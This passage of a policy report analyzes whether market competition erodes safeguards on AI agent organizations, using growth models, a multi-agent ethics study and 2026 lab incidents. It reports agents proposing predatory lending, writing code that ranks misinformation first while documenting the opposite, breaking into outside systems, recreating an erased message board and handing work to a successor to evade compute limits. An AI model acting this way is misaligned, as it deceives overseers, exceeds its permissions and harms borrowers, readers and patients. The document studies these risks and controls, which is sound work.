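### How fast market shares would change

A simple model shows how long displacement might take. Let the sales of constrained organizations grow at a continuous rate of g a year and those of unconstrained ones at g + d. If they start with sales of C₀ and U₀, the ratio between them after t years is

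C/U = (C₀/U₀) × exp(−dt).

The growth that both groups share cancels out, so after t years the ratio of the unconstrained group's market share to the constrained group's has grown by a factor of exp(dt), where d is the difference between their annual growth rates. A constrained group that starts with 90 percent of the market has nine times the unconstrained group's share. It falls to 50 percent of the market when exp(dt) reaches 9, which takes (ln 9)/d, or about 2.2/d, years.

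| d (per year) | From 90% to 50% | From 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 years | 44 years |
| 0.5 | 4.4 years | 8.8 years |
| 1 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |

If d is 0.1, governments have decades to respond, and the technology will probably have changed greatly before the constrained group loses its majority. If d is 1, the group may lose its majority before a legislature can finish debating a response.

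The safeguard premium compares costs at one moment, while d is a difference in growth per year. A constant premium by itself leaves the constrained firm a constant number of weeks behind. It produces a difference in growth only if lower costs lead to faster growth.

Reinvestment can do this. If both groups charge the same price and pay for their growth out of profits, then

d = (share of profit reinvested × difference in cost per success) / capital needed per yearly success.

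In this report's first example, a success cost $12.50 without the safeguard and $15.79 with it, a difference of $3.29. Those figures are invented, as are the capital figures below.

| Share of profit reinvested | Capital per yearly success | d | From 90% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | 0 | Never |
| Half | $30 | 0.055 | 40 years |
| All | $30 | 0.11 | 20 years |
| All | $6 | 0.55 | 4 years |

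The premium is 26 percent in every row. The price cancels out of the formula, but it still has to cover both groups' costs. If competition pushes the price below $15.79, the constrained firms lose money on every task and have to find new funds, leave the market or drop the safeguard. Outside investors who expect unconstrained firms to win can also finance them, making d much larger than profits alone would allow.

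The same curve can describe imitation. If constrained firms copy unconstrained ones at a rate proportional to how common unconstrained firms are, d measures the speed of copying. Copying could be fast, because a firm can switch off a safeguard without new factories or customers.

The advantage also has to last. Suppose d starts at 0.5 but halves every year because the safeguard hinders newer models less. The odds then only ever change by a factor of about two, and the constrained group's share falls from 90 percent and levels off at 81 percent. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards remain a disadvantage as technology changes, which will vary by safeguard and by task.

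### Better proposals and worse conduct

The experiments of Shen and colleagues provide the closest evidence on what buyers would reward. They gave ten tasks to an AI consultancy and two to an AI software team, and compared each organization with a single agent running on the same model. They based the consultancy tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalized companies, so each client request contained a temptation that real firms had given in to. A panel of seven models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, basing the ethics grades on principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models.

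In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 percent. It mentioned that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue because they often refinanced or paid late fees. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics (on a scale from 0 to 1), while organizations scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. In one example, the single agent refused to help target vulnerable people and proposed financial health programs. The organization proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them loans that led naturally to refinancing.

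In the software tasks, a program could measure the results. One task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. In one pair of runs, 20 percent of the single agent's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 88 percent of the organization's. The single agent's articles attracted 2.7 million views, and the organization's attracted 4.1 million. One of the organization's agents promised in the documentation to minimize misinformation, but another had written code that ranked misleading articles first. The other software task was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. The cheapest policies missed the most cases, and most of those policies came from organizations.

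The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. The table gives the organization's average score minus the single agent's.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | No clear change |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

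With Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1, both the ethics gap and the organization's business advantage almost disappeared in two of the three settings. Shen and colleagues also ran the consultancy tasks on three other models. They report a large ethics gap for Claude Sonnet 4 but no similar gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in an organization. Organizations running on GPT-5-mini often got worse business results than a single agent because their agents failed to send emails or formatted them wrongly.

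Refusals explain only part of the result. Single agents refused or replaced the client's request more often than organizations did, and a refusal scores well on ethics. Opus 4.1's single agents led on ethics by 2.92 points on the original 1-to-7 scale. Excluding all refusals reduced the lead to 2.27 points, so about 78 percent of the gap remained among proposals that did what the client had asked.

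Paid volunteers also rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organizations 0.38. The models' averages for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42. Each proposal had only one human rater, and the raters weren't experts in ethics, so their ratings support the direction of the gap more than its size.

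Shen and colleagues found that some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. To test whether a different arrangement of the agents would help, they sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, around a hub, without ranks or at random, and with different rules about who could write to whom. The results depended mainly on how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics. The arrangement made little difference, though hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both business and ethics scores.

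Review by other agents did not reliably catch problems either. In the software team, one agent wrote an evaluation script that favored misinformation. When asked for approval, a second agent gave it, although the second agent's own code took a more balanced approach. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Shen and colleagues didn't test a stricter form of review, and they leave monitoring agents and limits on the organization to future work.

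This study gives some support to premise 2. A client who looked only at business value would have chosen the Opus 4.1 organization, and the resulting harm would have fallen mainly on borrowers, readers and patients. The human ratings suggest that a client who cared about this harm could have recognized the problem in a written proposal. The problem would have been much harder to spot in the news software, because its documentation described the opposite of what the code did.

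But Shen and colleagues compared organizations to single agents, and the argument about competition requires comparing constrained organizations with unconstrained ones. They also designed tasks in which bad conduct improves business results, so their findings don't show how often it does so in ordinary business. Apart from the 90 consultancies, their closest test of a structural safeguard was varying the number of agents in the software team. With Opus 4.5, business scores rose and ethics scores fell as the number went from one to eight. A cap on the number of agents would then lower performance and improve conduct, which is the trade-off the argument depends on. The results from the 90 consultancies are evidence against that trade-off for restricted communication, since a firm that used a hub would have lost little performance and its conduct would not have improved.

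### Safeguards that pay for themselves

The best objection to premise 1 is that some safeguards make organizations more reliable, and competition spreads those safeguards instead of removing them. Cosmos Institute's *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* suggests that protecting the environment agents work in, not only the individual agents, may even give a speed advantage. This is plausibly because a firm can change an agent's permissions in minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer and may cause other problems.

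The evidence on communication links and budgets supports this objection for mild safeguards. The argument about competition applies to any further tightening of a limit that safety requires but that no longer improves the product.

A safeguard that makes commercial sense only because models are unreliable can also lose that justification when they improve, as resets did at Anthropic. Other safeguards may become more valuable as models improve, for instance if agents get better at exploiting excessive permissions, but these make commercial sense only if the firm itself suffers from the exploits.

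### Buyers who pay for assurance

Some buyers suffer directly when an agent goes wrong, and may pay for protection. Suppose a safeguard adds $3.29 to the cost of each task and lowers the chance of a damaging failure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A buyer should accept the higher price if each failure costs more than about $366. A hospital or a bank could easily lose more than that. For such buyers, safety is part of performance, and premise 2 is false.

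Buyers still have to know that the supplier uses the safeguard. If a buyer thinks there is only a 50% chance that it does, a failure has to cost about $731 before the extra payment is worthwhile. When buyers can't tell suppliers that use the safeguard from those that only claim to, both get the same price, but only the honest ones bear the cost.

Structural safeguards are easier to check than an agent's intentions. An inspector can check which tools the agent may use and whether its sessions really end. A contract could require such limits, and an independent auditor could test them by trying to make the agent exceed its permissions. The auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed its system, because a single software update can remove a safeguard.

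Company records are a poor substitute for such tests. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company in which agents in different departments each rewrote a record in a way that made sense for their own jobs. By the sixth round, the record no longer contained the cause of a service outage. The billing system showed the compensation clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and trigger a review. An auditor relying on the billing system would have seen the same wrong value.

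Buyers will also increasingly use their own agents to judge suppliers. Anthropic tested whether an agent could recognize a liar among four sources whose reports partly overlapped. The agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, without being warned that a source might be unreliable. As the liar lied more often, accuracy fell to about 62 percent with the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 percent with Mythos 5. Better models may therefore help buyers judge suppliers more accurately. But the agent could detect a lie only because other sources contradicted it, and a buyer often has no independent report on a supplier's internal safeguards.

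Even a fully informed buyer may not pay to prevent harm to others. In the lending task of Shen and colleagues, the bank asked for a strategy that it could defend against accusations of predatory lending. The AI organization's proposal included a plan to document the business reasons for its targeting in case regulators asked. Buyers in a market for assurance could reward such paperwork as readily as protection for borrowers. Premise 2 therefore fails mainly where the buyer is also the likely victim and can verify the safeguard.

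### Slack and loyal customers

Market leaders often earn more than they need to survive, and can spend some of the surplus on safety. A reviewer of Critch's post objected that the production web assumes too much efficiency, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist the changes. In the example above, a constrained firm that sells at $20 still earns $4.21 per success. If it doesn't need to grow as fast as its rivals, it can keep its safeguard as long as the price stays at $20.

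This is a sound objection to the claim that competition forces every firm to act at once. But slack only makes it possible to keep a safeguard. Shareholders can still ask why the firm gives up $3.29 per task, and managers need some other reason to keep the safeguard, such as fear of an accident or a commitment they can't easily break. Slack may also disappear quickly if a rival starts a price war.

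Displacement is also slower when customers are hard to win over. They may have trained their staff to use one supplier's agents, connected those agents to internal systems and stored years of work in them. Suppose 10 percent of the constrained group's customers review their supplier each year and a fifth of those leave. The group then loses 2 percent of its customers a year, and in a market of constant size its share takes about 29 years to fall from 90 to 50 percent.

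Customer loyalty protects safeguards much less in a fast-growing market, because many of the customers are new. If the market doubles in a year and every new customer chooses an unconstrained supplier, the constrained suppliers' share falls from 90 to 45 percent even though they haven't lost any customers. Loyalty also doesn't stop a supplier from dropping its own safeguards. If its customers can't easily leave, it may find dropping one safer.

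Premise 3 is therefore most convincing for young, growing markets with low switching costs, and for firms that use AI organizations to improve their own AI. In established markets, displacement could take so long that internal change becomes the greater threat.

### Failures that hurt the firm itself

An AI organization without safeguards may harm the firm that owns it. If its agents sabotaged each other, as agents did in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, the firm could lose its own service and have to pay for the repair. The firm would then have good reason to restrict its agents' permissions, whatever outsiders thought.

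Serious failures can also slow the growth of unconstrained firms as a group. If failures put these firms out of business at a rate of h a year, the group's growth advantage falls from d to d − h. The advantage disappears when the yearly chance of ruin is about 10 percent if d is 0.1, or about 39 percent if d is 0.5.

Few failures are so destructive, and many come late. A firm that outgrows its rival at a rate of 0.5 a year becomes about twelve times as large relative to that rival in five years, and may then survive a failure that would have destroyed it at the start. A company also can't pay for more harm than its assets and insurance cover, so other people bear most of the harm from the worst disasters. Constrained firms may also suffer if an accident makes customers distrust all AI organizations.

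The cases behind the consultancy tasks show that harming outsiders can become very expensive for a firm. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending, and Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion after cheating on emissions tests. But Shen and colleagues note that discriminatory lending and emissions fraud have each led to action against several companies, so the risk of punishment did not deter every firm.

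Penalties of this kind come from the state, and premise 4 assumes that the state does too little. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away. In one version of Critch's story, governments demand detailed reports from automated companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The stricter countries then have to loosen their rules too or lose influence. So a national rule could fail even if every company in the country obeyed it.

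Critch doesn't claim that competition always lowers safety standards. He cites policy research that found historical cases where competition raised them or kept them at a middle level, and that predicts the effect will vary by industry.

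## What has removed safeguards and what has kept them

Events in 2026 allow a first test of the premise that nothing outside the market offsets the advantage of going without safeguards. In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development, citing competition as a reason. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped or delayed valuable work on safety grounds.

### A promise that depends on rivals

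Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the October 2024 version kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

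Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Its commitments to delay depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors near the frontier can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
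| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitment in the first row lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A highly capable model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. If the argument about competition is right, safeguards would erode when close competitors have weak ones, but none of the rows covers that case.

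Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

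Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise before any rival had pulled ahead, because it expected rivals to do so. This supports the claim that fear of competition can weaken a safeguard even when a company has not lost customers.

Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic had also found fixed lists of required controls too rigid for future models. The new version kept the protections against chemical and biological misuse and added public risk reports every three to six months. It removed a promise about future models but did not remove any limits on Anthropic's existing agents.

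Anthropic (2026) notes in its version history that an April revision makes it clearer that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit. This freedom is weaker than a duty to pause, because managers would have to choose to pause just when it was most expensive. The conditional duty may also seldom apply. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that leading US developers were often only a few months apart.

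### Pauses in 2026

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Both companies then paused some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| Company | What it paused | Duration | Outcome |
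|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Restarted, with some smaller runs still on hold |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after a second incident in September | 11 days | Resumed on October 1 without internet access |
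| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Ended by August 31 | Resumed under new rules |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Postponed from November to January |

OpenAI's first reaction was broader than the table shows. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided for each type of work whether that work could resume. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted.

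The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports when training resumed, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports how long the pause lasted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had also paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole runs.

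Anthropic began a security effort in early April, before the July incidents, because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs.

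Pauses determine when a company trains or tests its models, but they are not structural safeguards because they put no lasting limit on what agents can remember, whom they can contact or what they can use. These pauses show only that two companies accepted delays of several weeks for the sake of caution, sometimes without an incident that forced them to.

### Safeguards that missed the dangerous work

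OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the July incident but had not applied them to the evaluations where it began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

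By spring 2026, Anthropic had grown so much that it was producing training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks, faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April, the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as tasks that rewarded cheating. Its security effort also failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

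At both companies, the work spread or grew beyond what the safeguards covered, so a firm can lose protection without weakening a rule. Nobody seems to have removed a safeguard to gain an advantage. Competition may still have contributed, since a company in less of a hurry could have waited for its checks to catch up, but neither company blames it.

### New limits on groups of agents

OpenAI's main structural response was to restrict access. It required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent privileges. It also designed network controls so that one compromised service could not open a path to the internet by itself. Later it moved training offline and had its own agents attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the results, which include escapes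 from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks. The company says it fixed the flaws before training resumed.

OpenAI still lets agents communicate, and it trains them to cooperate on shared tasks through an approved tool. It believes this training led other agents to seek contact where it was not allowed. It is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which changes the agents rather than how they are set up. If OpenAI is right about the cause, a firm that benefits from agents cooperating on some tasks may need stronger barriers between them everywhere else.

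The incident also shows how two other safeguards can fail. In early July, OpenAI unintentionally erased the agents' message board while rebuilding a shared service, and the agents had a new board by July 8. Clearing a group's shared memory does little good if its members can immediately create a new one. Limits on each agent's resources were also inadequate. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that as the agent that created the board ran low on its computing budget, it passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources.

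Even so, the measures the two companies described in August do not include scheduled resets, memory limits or mixed models. Anthropic concentrated on isolation and monitoring. Its clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. If a model tries to escape its test environment, a classifier stops the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also asks outside partners to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default, to state in every prompt what is off limits, and to monitor runs continuously.

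OpenAI says that its stricter security has caused "great cost and delays", but it gives a figure only for monitoring. Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much inference compute (the computation models use when they run) as the work it monitors, although this varies a lot with the type of work. If computation is the only expense and monitoring doesn't affect the success rate, the safeguard premium is 20 percent. If false alarms also end 2 percent of the tasks that would have succeeded, the premium rises to about 22 percent (1.20/0.98 ≈ 1.22).

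That is close to the 26 percent in this report's invented example, and OpenAI accepted it for all training and evaluation that uses tools and involves its stronger models. The monitoring also takes staff time. When an alert concerns a critical security boundary, on-call teams have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm; otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also planned similar monitoring for customers who use Astra, its most capable model at the time, and warned them that the checks could slow or stop legitimate work.

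### The commercial price of caution

None of the delays has led to a clear commercial loss so far. OpenAI postponed parts of Astra's development and release but published no estimate of lost revenue. Investors did react in Anthropic's case.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Some reports, such as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), instead describe a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues.

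*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

This is weak evidence against the premise that investors reward only performance. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have thought that Anthropic could withstand the delay or would benefit from the regulation it proposed the same day. Smaller research runs also continued, which offset part of the lost time. Six weeks is still a large concession between rivals who are a few months apart, since it is almost half the gap if the gap is three months.

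Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that Anthropic must stay near the front of the race to set an example for the industry, which pushes others to race too.

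The argument about competition leaves out the market for skilled staff, which the same essay describes. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices led them to join. He finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. thezvi calls this a good mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Recruits can also reward only the practices they know about, and few outsiders know how a company arranges its agents.

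### Rules that bind every rival

Voluntary delays depend on managers' willingness to make them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

A rule that binds all competitors removes the relative cost of a safeguard and leaves only the absolute cost. In the invented example, every organization would pay $15.79 per success instead of $12.50. Customers might buy less, but they couldn't switch to a cheaper supplier that had no safeguards. The rule would still affect some firms more than others. Required resets hurt a firm more if its agents learn a lot on the job, and a small firm has fewer tasks over which to spread the cost of compliance.

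The rule also has to make cheating unprofitable. A firm that completes a million tasks a year would save $3.29 million by secretly dropping the safeguard. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to be more than $32.9 million.

A national rule doesn't bind foreign rivals, but domestic firms may have enough of a lead to absorb some delay. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months. A six-week delay for all US developers would use up between 12 and 23 percent of that lead without changing how those developers rank against each other. Repeated delays would eventually use up all of it.

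Existing laws do little to keep structural safeguards in place. GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws require developers of the most advanced models to manage severe risks and report serious incidents, but largely let them choose their safeguards. None requires resets, mixed models or limits on which agents may communicate. The EU act comes closest, with rules for high-risk uses that require automatic logs and humans who can stop the system. California's law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, but they can openly revise them, as Anthropic did.

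Amodei wants federal legislation that includes risk assessments before training or internal use, mandatory independent testing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to control the pace of development. UA.News quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

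As the press describes them, neither proposal specifies how to arrange groups of agents, but a regulator who had to approve internal use could demand limits on those arrangements. The regulator could draw on the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy, under which a developer's safety case will probably have to include internal compartmentalization and restrictions on what AI systems can do once they have enough access to sabotage important work. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

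### Liability and insurance

Liability makes firms bear the cost of harm they cause to others. In the earlier example with invented figures for harm, the safeguard costs $3.29 per success and prevents $5.59 of harm, so a firm gains from keeping it if the firm would otherwise bear more than 59 percent of that harm. Suppose victims can trace and prove two thirds of the harm, but the firm can afford to pay only 80 percent of their claims. The firm then bears 53 percent of the harm, and dropping the safeguard still saves it 31 cents per success. If the law requires insurance that pays all valid claims, the firm's share rises to 67 percent, and keeping the safeguard saves it 44 cents per success.

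These figures assume that the insurer prices each firm's risk accurately. If it charged every firm the same premium, a firm could drop its safeguard without paying more. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers adjust premiums to an agent's role and tasks, and refuse cover to agents without sufficient controls. If customers or the law required insurance, an insurer's refusal would effectively ban the agent. But insurers may have little basis for pricing risks that have no record of past claims.

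Groups of agents make it hard to establish who is responsible, because a harmful result may come from many small decisions. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of holding its employees liable individually. Courts could treat a group of agents similarly, provided someone can identify the group and its owner.

Victims may also depend on the firm to tell them what happened. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI found these cases in its own review after the July incident, and some of the organizations might never have identified the source. A firm that expects to be sued has less reason to conduct such a review, so liability works better with a duty to report incidents.

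### Audits

Audits weaken the premise that buyers cannot judge safety. They can also uncover problems that the firm has missed. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

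The incidents of 2026 occurred in internal research and evaluations, where companies used fewer safeguards than in their products. An audit for customers that covered only the public product would have missed the agents that caused the harm. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators addresses this problem, because evaluators with an employee's access could also examine internal work.

Access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will recognize a problem. Anthropic admits that its own audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in its cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a task with no permitted solution. A structural safeguard, such as a blocked internet connection, is easier to check.

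An auditor's report changes competition only if someone acts on it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers to publish their disagreements with its risk reports, but their findings don't oblige the company to stop. Amodei's proposed law would let a regulator block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks.

### Agreements between competitors

Competitors could also agree to keep a safeguard. In its August post, Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from coordination across the field, which outsiders must be able to verify. Some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more such coordination. The letter concerned the pace of development, and Anthropic does not mention it covering limits on groups of agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by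 Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a policy framework on pace is due by that date.

An agreement holds only if its members notice cheating soon enough. Suppose a firm gains D per week by secretly dropping a safeguard. Its rivals notice after T weeks and drop theirs too, which costs the firm L per week compared with continued cooperation. If the agreement would otherwise have lasted H weeks, cheating doesn't pay as long as

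D × T < L × (H − T).

In an invented example where the gain is $3 million a week, the loss is $1 million a week and the agreement lasts one year, the rivals have to discover the violation within 13 weeks. If the firms expect one of them to gain a decisive lead in 12 weeks, the limit falls to three weeks. Agreements therefore become harder to maintain when the firms think the race is nearly over.

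An agreement to pause is easier to verify than an agreement to keep structural safeguards. Rivals have some chance of noticing that a company has started a huge training run or released a model, but they can't see from outside whether its agents still start each session with an empty context. An agreement on structural safeguards would need inspectors whom all sides trust, or tamper-proof records of how each company's agents ran.

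Anthropic's policy contains a one-sided version of such an agreement. The company promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all those near the frontier have contained catastrophic risk. If every company made the same promise, they could all be careful together, or they could all wait for proof that the others had started and change nothing. Public evidence of each company's safeguards makes the first outcome more likely.

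### Markets with built-in limits

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose building such forces into the markets where agents trade with one another. Agents would operate in a controlled environment and could reach the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure only through monitored gateways. The proposal has four layers: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. As with mixed models, the layers protect well together only if they tend to fail in different cases.

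Several of the market rules would reduce the advantage of an organization without safeguards:

| Rule | How it works | Effect on an unconstrained organization |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Buyers can see which agents meet a safety standard | Loses buyers who will pay for safety |
| Charges | Agents pay for harm and congestion they cause | Has higher costs |
| Deposits | An agent forfeits money if an overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently | Risks a loss on each important task |
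| Circuit breakers | The market slows or stops agents when signs of risk exceed a threshold | Gains less from speed |
| Dynamic caps | The market isolates a group or limits its resources if it gathers computing power or creates agents too quickly | Grows more slowly |
| Registered identities | Each agent, including any created by other agents, has a verified legal owner | Can't easily avoid liability |

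For example, agents that share a database could fill it with duplicates, making it slower and less accurate for everyone. The market could charge for each addition based on how much it overlaps with existing entries, so an agent would pay a high fee for material that was 95 percent redundant and little for new, verifiable information. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a tiny tax on every interaction, modeled on financial transaction taxes, to discourage agents from flooding each other with requests.

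Deposits work even if the buyer doesn't care about safety. In the earlier example, the safeguard was worth its price to a buyer who would lose more than about $366 from a failure. A deposit of that size gives the supplier the same incentive to use the safeguard, as long as the overseer catches every failure. A firm with little cash may not be able to tie up that much money for thousands of tasks at once, so requiring deposits could favor large firms.

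Dynamic caps and circuit breakers are meant to keep the advantage of going without safeguards from compounding. An unconstrained organization could still be cheaper to run, but it couldn't turn its lead into unlimited growth within the market. Capable agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, for instance by spreading out their transactions, so Tomašev and colleagues want some thresholds to be secret and to change over time, as in a financial audit. They also want to check both results and messages for suspicious patterns, because agents can coordinate prices without communicating.

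Nobody has tested this combination of rules, and Tomašev and colleagues call for prototypes in narrow, well-controlled settings first. Their certificates depend on a reputation system that buyers can observe perfectly, which is hard to achieve when even developers overlook gaps in their own safeguards. Human approval of important actions may be too slow for a market that has to stay competitive. The central bodies that run the market would be attractive targets, and a company or group of agents that captured them could switch off the safeguards or use them against others.

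Markets also compete with each other, so one that charges fees, demands deposits and sometimes halts trading will lose business to one that does none of this, unless buyers value the protection or the law requires it. Tomašev and colleagues want common international standards so that no country becomes a haven for unsafe agents.
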